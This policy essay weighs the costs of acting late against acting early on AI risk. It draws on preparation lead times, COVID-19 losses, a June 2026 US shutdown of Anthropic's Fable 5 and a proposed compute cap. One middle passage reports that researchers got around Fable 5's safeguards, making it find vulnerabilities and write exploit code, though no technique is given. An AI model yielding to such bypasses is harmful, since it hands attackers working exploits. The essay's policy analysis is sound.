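People who act too late on a danger also suffer losses, which are as easy to exaggerate as the harm from acting early. Whether they are late depends on how long they need to prepare.

### How long preparations take

| Preparation | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American framework for testing AI models before release | President's order, June 2026 | Officials complete the text, August 2026 | 2 months |
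| British AI Safety Institute | Government announces a taskforce, April 2023 | Institute opens, November 2023 | 7 months |
| German AI security institute | International commitment, May 2024 | Government decides to create it, June 2026 | 2 years, before opening |
| World Health Organization's pandemic agreement | Countries agree to negotiate, December 2021 | Countries adopt it, May 2025 | 3½ years, with an annex still to write |
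| European standards for high-risk AI | Commission's request, May 2023 | Unfinished in June 2026 | More than 3 years |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Duties begin, December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| Treaty to protect the ozone layer | Chemists' warning, 1974 | Treaty takes effect, 1989 | 15 years |

The 2026 postponement added 16 months to the wait for the EU's high-risk duties, which was already more than five years under the original schedule. The quick preparations relied on existing people and powers. President Trump gave the work on the American framework to established bodies such as the National Security Agency. Germany, by contrast, had to decide which authorities would run its new institute. LawAI, a legal research group, considers the scope of the institute's mandate the most important open question.

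Skilled people take years to train but can change jobs quickly. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years. But in the month before it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A country can redirect good researchers in an emergency only if it already has them.

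Past lead times can overstate how long preparation will take, because people work faster when they are frightened. Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one. Past lead times can also understate it when they come from famous successes such as the ozone treaty, which make diplomacy look quicker than it is. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, some forty years after governments began discussing one, and it still isn't in force.

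### The asteroid and the treaty

In the interviews that Obsolete introduced, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI to an asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2067. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. In the same collection, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that international coordination on AI may take decades, so it has to begin early even if the danger is far off.

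Russell is right that a distant date alone is not a reason to wait. But in his asteroid analogy, astronomers would know what the asteroid was and where it was going, so engineers could start on the right problem at once. A small push decades before impact would also deflect it more than a large one in the last year. People preparing for transformative AI don't know when it will arrive or what the most dangerous systems will be like, and some of their early work will be useless.

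In the two-period example from the timing models, a preparation costs 10 units and saves 60 if it is the right kind. Suppose its lead time is so long that a government that waits gets no protection, which is the most favorable case for starting early. If q is the chance that the preparation chosen now is the right kind, starting is worth 60q − 10 units, so it is worthwhile only if q is above one in six. If there is also an even chance that AI arrives before the preparation is ready, q has to be above one in three. If q is lower than that, the government does better not to start, even though it will then face AI unprepared.

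Krueger's argument is strongest for people who expect transformative AI late. If a treaty takes twenty years and diplomats begin in 2026, it will be ready in 2046, eight years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Anyone who expects transformative AI within five years needs an agreement that can be ready much sooner.

Early groundwork can shorten the last stage of a negotiation. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their governments had been discussing a test ban for five years and knew they couldn't agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they left those out. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had also given them a strong reason to settle.

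The diplomats who wrote the 1987 ozone treaty didn't need to know how large a cut would be enough, because they made the treaty easy to tighten. They first asked countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and within three years the countries had agreed to phase them out.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht tries to separate useful early work on AI from the rest. Leicht expects most detailed policies for superintelligence to miss the point, because we know very little about the systems, the risks or the governments that will face them. Leicht thinks it would be better to help officials understand AI, prepare for job losses, and spread access to AI so that fewer countries feel threatened. The argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive at least some years after human-level AI, and Leicht accepts that it doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence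 explosion. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes that assumption harder to rely on.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) applies similar reasoning to law. It recommends regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, because any criteria for singling out particular models will be hard for legislators to keep up to date. American law already treats insurers and financial firms this way, since their products also change quickly.

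### What COVID-19 cost and what preparation could have saved

COVID-19 is probably the best-measured recent case of late preparation. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund estimated that lost economic output through 2024 would total about $13.8 trillion.

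No preparation would have prevented all of that loss, so comparing the total with the price of a stockpile would overstate the cost of being late. That cost is the part of the loss that preparation would have prevented, minus what the preparation would have cost.

The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that a good pandemic preparedness system would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, some of which governments were already spending. Marani and colleagues (2021) used four centuries of epidemic records to estimate that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss of output is therefore 2% of $13.8 trillion, or $276 billion a year. Under the cost-loss rule, the system is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 11% of that loss (31/276). Counting deaths would lower this threshold.

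In this one case, twenty years of preparation before 2020 would have cost about $620 billion. If it had prevented a quarter of the lost output, it would have saved about $3.5 trillion, so being late cost roughly $2.8 trillion. That is only a fifth of the total loss. If preparation had prevented just 4% of the loss, it would not have paid for itself even with a pandemic at the end of the twenty years, unless we also count the lives saved.

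The share that preparation would have prevented is the least certain number here. In November 2025 Britain's public inquiry accepted modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This is about a tenth of the roughly 230,000 people who died in the United Kingdom over the pandemic, and some of those 23,000 might have caught the virus later anyway. The estimate also measures the harm from responding late rather than preparing late, though better preparation might have helped officials respond sooner, for instance by giving them enough tests to see how fast the virus was spreading.

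Some evidence points the other way. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per head than many countries ranked far below them. The index may have measured the wrong things, or preparation may matter less than how leaders use it. In either case, a government can't assume that money labelled "preparedness" will prevent harm.

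Some early pandemic preparation was of the wrong kind. Britain's Covid inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on flu. France had let its mask stock run down.

Before COVID-19, American government scientists had studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape that a vaccine needs. When Chinese researchers published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna could design a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. The MERS research accounts for only part of this benefit, but it shows how much people can gain by preparing for a danger similar to the one that eventually comes.

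### The American controls of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specified that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

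Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a few partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

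Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the Commerce Department's letter followed within about a day. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

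It is unclear how dangerous the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts. If Anthropic is right, the government used one of its most disruptive measures in response to something close to a false alarm.

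The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the fix continued to disrupt users' work after the shutdown ended.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI had planned a wider launch and wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The government cleared the model for broad release on 8 July.

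Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026, published in Lawfare in October) asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, for the Center for American Progress, makes the case for calling the arrangement licensing. No single step created a licence, but after what happened to Anthropic, any company that received a "voluntary" request from the government could guess what might happen if it refused.

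Conner works for a progressive think tank that strongly distrusts Trump, but others reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as an involuntary approval system in practice. Axios, in its *AI+ Government* newsletter, attributed major uncertainty to case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of the shutdown. Rasser emphasises that it cut off customers around the world for 18 days and might push some of them towards Chinese models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued the government, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks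 had used for a year would do far more damage.

### Whether earlier rules would have helped

A law requiring tests before release might have changed less than its supporters think. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American and British governments and private groups, for thousands of hours in total, but the Amazon report still surprised the American government. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to tricks that get around its safeguards, so officials will face the same decision again no matter how much testing is done before release.

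They lacked an agreed way to make it. Rasser proposes an agency that would ask for a patch and monitoring after a narrow failure, restrict access after a more serious one, and issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. It could review an urgent claim in 72 hours but would then have to publish a written decision within 30 days. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a patch would have been enough in June.

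Rasser also wants a 30-day review before release and argues that a scheduled review costs less than an unpredictable shutdown. His argument depends on the review running alongside the company's own tests, as he expects. If the review instead delayed every launch by 30 days, each delay would be longer than the time Fable 5 was unavailable. The review would also need staff and funding. The Commerce Department's testing centre has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. One estimate Rasser cites puts the cost of equipping it properly at $84 million a year.

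The government might have had more practice if Trump had kept Biden's 2023 order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the new order are similar to those in the old one. By late June, some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Still, officials wouldn't have learned from the old order's reporting duties how to judge a trick that defeats a model's safeguards.

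Late preparation may not explain the June order. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. The Pentagon had also been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic since early in the year. A government that wants to act case by case might do so whatever laws it inherits. But the Commerce Department may have had few other tools, and a statute would have given Anthropic something definite to appeal to in court.

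Earlier rules would probably have helped by settling procedure, but not by trying to describe the danger. Legislators in 2024 couldn't have known which software flaws a model would find two years later, but they could have decided who has to prove what, how quickly, and who hears the appeal. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

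### A year bought with a cap on research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies limit the share they use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would give governments and companies another year before the intelligence explosion.

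The estimate assumes that an intelligence explosion is coming soon enough to delay, that the companies obey, and that the cap covers nearly everything that matters. Larsen and Dean's cap applies to any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and to AI systems that do research inside the company. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for such work before the cap, so it would have to give up more than three-quarters of its research computing.

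If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 15% of it in two years would be almost as much as 64% is today. A fixed percentage therefore delays research more than it limits it. Larsen and Dean accept that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want people to use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

A year is shorter than most of the lead times above. It would have been enough to open the British institute, but not to finish Europe's standards or the pandemic agreement. Larsen and Dean published their proposal only six weeks before the cap was meant to start, so companies would have to adopt it voluntarily. It would help if negotiators had done most of their work before the year began.

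Cheating is another problem. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

Disclosure is the easier part to defend if transformative AI turns out to be far away. Companies would have to do some accounting and give up some secrecy, but a legislature that later wanted a cap could write the law faster because companies would already have tested the method. The group's earlier post, *How to pace the US frontier*, recommends that the government also learn to measure what the most advanced models can do, which would be useful on almost any timeline.

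If no intelligence explosion was near, the cap would delay better products for no gain in safety. Companies wouldn't waste the computing power they saved, because they could use it to serve customers. The share of computing power used for this rises from 19% to 51% in the illustration.

### Costs people have seen and costs they predict

The case for treating waiting as the worse mistake is weaker because the largest harm from waiting would be a catastrophe caused by AI, which is still a forecast. The observed losses from preparing late for AI, such as the June shutdown, are small by comparison. Some costs of acting early have already occurred, such as France's unused vaccine and the fees that companies paid to prepare for postponed EU rules.

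Transformative AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and sceptics argue that governments are therefore spending real money to avoid imaginary losses. They have a point, since some forecasters have already had to change their predicted dates. Supporters of early action answer that a catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no record beforehand, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether the risk is 1% or 20%. That is true, but it also means supporters can't point to past losses, as advocates of pandemic stockpiles could.

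Each side also leaves out some of its own forecasts. The largest possible costs of early action are predictions too, including the lives that delayed medical advances would have saved and the strength of China's chip industry in 2035. Supporters of early action usually say more about how bad the catastrophe would be than about how much of it their measure would prevent, which is just as uncertain.

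A government can ask how wrong a forecast would have to be to change its decision. The testing programme in the earlier example cost 2 units and was forecast to save 5 on average. A sceptic should reject it only if the forecast saving is more than two and a half times too high. If a cheaper measure with the same expected saving cost 0.1 units, the forecast would have to be more than 50 times too high. This is a good reason to begin with what a post on the blog Noahpinion calls "low-regret" actions. The case for a long pause in AI development, where the costs could also be very large, depends almost entirely on the forecast, so the sceptics' demand for evidence is stronger there.

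Governments can test some of these forecasts before a crisis. Rasser's 72-hour review is as untested as the states' emergency vaccination plans were in 1976. The Commerce Department's testing centre could run a drill using a false report about a real model and measure how long its 30 people take to complete the review.
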